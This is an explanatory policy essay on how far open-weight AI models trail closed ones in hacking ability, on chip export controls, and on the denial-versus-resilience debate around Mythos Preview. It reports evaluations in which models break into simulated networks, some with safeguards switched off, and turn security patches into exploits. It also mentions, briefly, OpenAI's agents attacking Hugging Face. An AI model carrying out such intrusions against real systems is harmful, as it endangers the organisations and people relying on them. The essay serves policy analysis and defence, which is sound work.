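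For military and criminal uses, a general score matters less than skill at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured that skill with 70 short tasks and some simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

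CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar result. It rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills close to those of Opus 4.6 and its general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models lagging closed ones by 5.7 months on a set of 291 cyber tasks. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024; the match between the two figures is a coincidence. If both are right, an open model can typically handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

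The most recent estimate is from October 2026. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on an index of cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 had become the best open model.

| Published | Ability compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General, from 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| May 2026, Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
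| 2026, Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table does not show a clear trend, because the groups used different tests and rules for deciding when a model had caught up. AISI's two figures, which are more comparable, suggest that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. But AISI warned that we cannot infer from this whether open models will quickly match the unusually large advances of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

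Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders cannot score them. But the gap could also be narrower, because AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and a determined attacker might do more.

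Lower prices also narrow the gap in practice. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In a later test by the company Vals, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 percent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder break-in, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's. An attacker who can make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's may not mind using the weaker model, although repetition helps less on hard problems.

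### Why these lags do not measure the controls

It is unclear how much of the four-to-seven-month lag is due to controls, because nobody has observed this market without them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and all the measurements above start later. Without the restrictions, the best open models might be one month behind, or as far behind as they are now.

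Some of the gap clearly has nothing to do with export controls. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and two days later GPT-5. In Edwards and Emberson's data, the open model scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. OpenAI could buy all the American chips it could afford, so this nine-point gap reflects its choice about what to give away. The gap is slightly larger than the eight points that separated the best open models from the frontier in early 2026.

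The comparison also does not separate the effect of openness from the effect of being developed in China, because Chinese companies made the best open models. Alibaba's closed model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 149.1 in spring 2026, almost the same as Z.ai's open GLM-5.1 at 149.9, and was still behind the American models. A shortage of chips may be the reason, but so may less money, less experience or a later start. Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag.

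Researchers could learn more from a change in the rules. The November 2026 restrictions on renting chips apply to Chinese companies but leave European ones such as Mistral largely free to rent. If Chinese open models fall further behind over the next year while Mistral's do not, the restrictions are probably part of the reason. Researchers would still have to account for stockpiled chips and rented clusters that the restrictions do not cover.

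### Whether to deny access or prepare for it

If controls on AI can only delay its spread, their value depends on what people do in the meantime. The main advocates of stricter denial are Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that large states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, but that terrorists and small outlaw states are less predictable, so other states have to limit what these groups can do.

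Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete ones. Governments would also help protect model weights, and companies would build safeguards against malicious use. Rival states could agree to this because terrorists threaten all of them.

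Controls on producers make the most sense for weapons that could kill millions of people. Societies usually adapt to a new danger after it has harmed them, as they did with car accidents and computer viruses, but that approach is too dangerous for engineered pandemics. If one attack could be catastrophic, even a one-year delay is very valuable, and so is reducing the number of people who could attempt an attack.

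The argument is weakest in its comparison of chips with uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train models and their performance, and conclude that restricting chips substantially limits what rogue actors can do. That correlation explains why chips matter so much at the frontier, but it does not show that a dangerous ability will still need as many chips in five years. Tracking every large data centre is feasible, but tracking every eight-chip server would be much harder and more intrusive.

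Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also object to the burden such controls would place on developers and ordinary users, who have done nothing wrong. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a government serious about denying AI capabilities would have to restrict open models, and even paid access to closed ones, and would need more power each time copying became easier. They ask supporters to state in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

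They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and the delay formula supports them on this point. A breakthrough that suddenly made training ten times cheaper would exactly cancel the delay from a tenfold control. A society that had relied on the control and neglected its defences would then face the danger unprepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these programs and had an advantage because they could test their own systems from the inside. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the older programs mostly found flaws and attackers still needed skill to exploit them, whereas the newest AI models can also exploit them.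 Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies will need a lot of support.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful way to fit restrictions and resilience together. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Producer controls work on the first two stages, and what they call adaptation works on the other three. For an attack on a power grid, better detection and international prosecution could discourage people from trying (avoidance), stronger cyber defences could make the attack fail (defence), and spare equipment and repair plans could restore power sooner (remedy).

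Adaptation still works after a model leaks, and it does not take the model away from people who use it well. Bernardi and his co-authors present it as a complement to controls. They compare controls to cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adaptation to building sea walls. The comparison also suggests a danger in relying on either one, because people who expect a sea wall to protect them may do less to cut emissions, and governments that expect controls to hold may put off building defences.

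Toner joins the two approaches through what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She supports modest controls that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the strongest models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. Governments can also lengthen it without restricting anyone, by recognising a capability earlier. If testers can tell in January that models will be able to help novices make a known pathogen by July, defenders gain six months.

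Much of this argument is less polarised than it sounds. Toner says that many people who call for nonproliferation, when she presses them, want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept some of that. The main disagreement is with those who want to deny access indefinitely, which is very hard to defend because any given capability gets cheaper over time.

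A common reply is that defenders need not deny anyone a fixed capability, because they will always have better models than the attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. The AI company Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a better model helps only if somebody connects it to the system that needs protecting. A critic of open release quoted in the article objected that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

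A delay has some value even if nobody prepares. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-aided attacks would cause $12 billion of damage a year once criminals had a certain model. A six-month delay would prevent $6 billion of damage. If defenders also used those months to make repairs they would otherwise never have made, and the repairs cut later damage by a quarter, they would save another $3 billion every year. After two years, the repairs would have saved as much as the delay itself. A short delay can therefore be worth paying for, and most of its value can depend on what defenders do.

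Toner does not claim that her approach is sure to work. If AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

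### What defenders did after Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was nearly a trial of this strategy, because Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. So everyone could see what attackers might soon be able to do while few of them could do it yet.

Large software companies used the time well. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used their private access to find and fix flaws, and suggests that a few weeks' lead might have been all that such defenders needed. Anthropic claimed that Project Glasswing, its programme for these organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Public disclosures of serious flaws also rose sharply. Epoch AI thinks that AI almost certainly made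 flaws easier to find, but that some of the increase may have come from more people looking.

Comparing companies with and without access to Mythos gives a better idea of its effect. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that compared 13 large American companies in the programme with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The increase was only about 40 percent when the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China. The smaller figure is more believable because those companies are more like the 13, but it may still overstate Mythos's effect, since Anthropic chose the participants and may have picked companies that were already expanding their security work.

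Finding a flaw does not protect users until they receive the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. When programmers repair open-source software, anyone can study the change to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model could do this before the update reached users. In a controlled experiment, GLM-5.3 succeeded against six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use AI to find and publish thousands of fixes therefore also help attackers, unless they deliver the updates faster.

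Firefox normally updates itself, so its users are exposed only briefly, but many hospitals and factories depend on old equipment that they cannot update without interrupting their work. WannaCry spread 59 days after Microsoft released a fix, and attackers with a capable open model may need far less time. For these hospitals and factories, money for staff and replacement equipment may do more good than a few extra months for somebody else to find flaws in their equipment.

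By late October, people had begun to call a wave of disclosures of critical security flaws "Black October", according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that cyber responders were struggling to keep up. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. That is plausible, but an overstretched team may miss an attack. Disclosures are also a poor measure of harm, because they count reported flaws rather than break-ins.

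Government policy made the buffer less useful than it could have been. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House stalled a plan to give more companies access to Mythos, and officials reportedly cited a shortage of computing power. The government's restrictions on Anthropic in June also briefly took new tools away from defenders. A control that keeps a model from attackers can easily defeat its purpose if it also keeps the model from defenders making repairs.

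CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out in June, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Some observers already thought that limiting access was pointless. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that month that AI was speeding up attacks, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as an admission that they could no longer keep such capabilities from malicious users. This was premature, but by October Lee and Barry put the best open model about where the closed frontier had been in March or April, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview had either arrived or was close.

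The buffer therefore lasted at least several months, during which big technology companies repaired a great deal of widely used software. Those repairs protect many people who have never heard of Mythos. This experience supports both Toner's case for short delays combined with urgent repairs and Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that access for a few large companies does not do enough for hospitals and small agencies. It provides little evidence for or against the stricter controls that Hendrycks and his co-authors want, because nobody had adopted them.

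A stronger test of defences would be to count the important systems that still had known serious flaws on the day a comparable open model appeared. A low number would mean that the buffer had lasted long enough. If the number were high, defenders would mostly have found flaws without fixing them.

### Longer preparations

Another buffer period has already begun. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run with the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models received only a goal and had to research a way in themselves.

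The test made the attack easier than it would often be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but his agency told organisations to review their risks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models remain six to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear around March or April 2027. But a jump of this size could take longer to copy, as AISI warned in July.

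A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but biological defences take much longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that governments cannot wait until a model can help people make pathogens before they develop vaccines, expand disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. If these preparations take three years and the buffer lasts six months, they have to begin two and a half years before the model exists. Governments would have to spend money on a danger nobody had yet demonstrated, which they are usually reluctant to do.

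A biological attack still requires physical work, which gives governments other places to intervene. An attacker must obtain materials and equipment, and needs practical skill that a model may not be able to teach. Toner, along with Kapoor and Narayanan, supports screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences. This is also a producer control, but it applies to companies that make a physical product and can check each order before shipping it. Screening could keep working after the AI model has spread, as long as attackers cannot easily make the DNA themselves.
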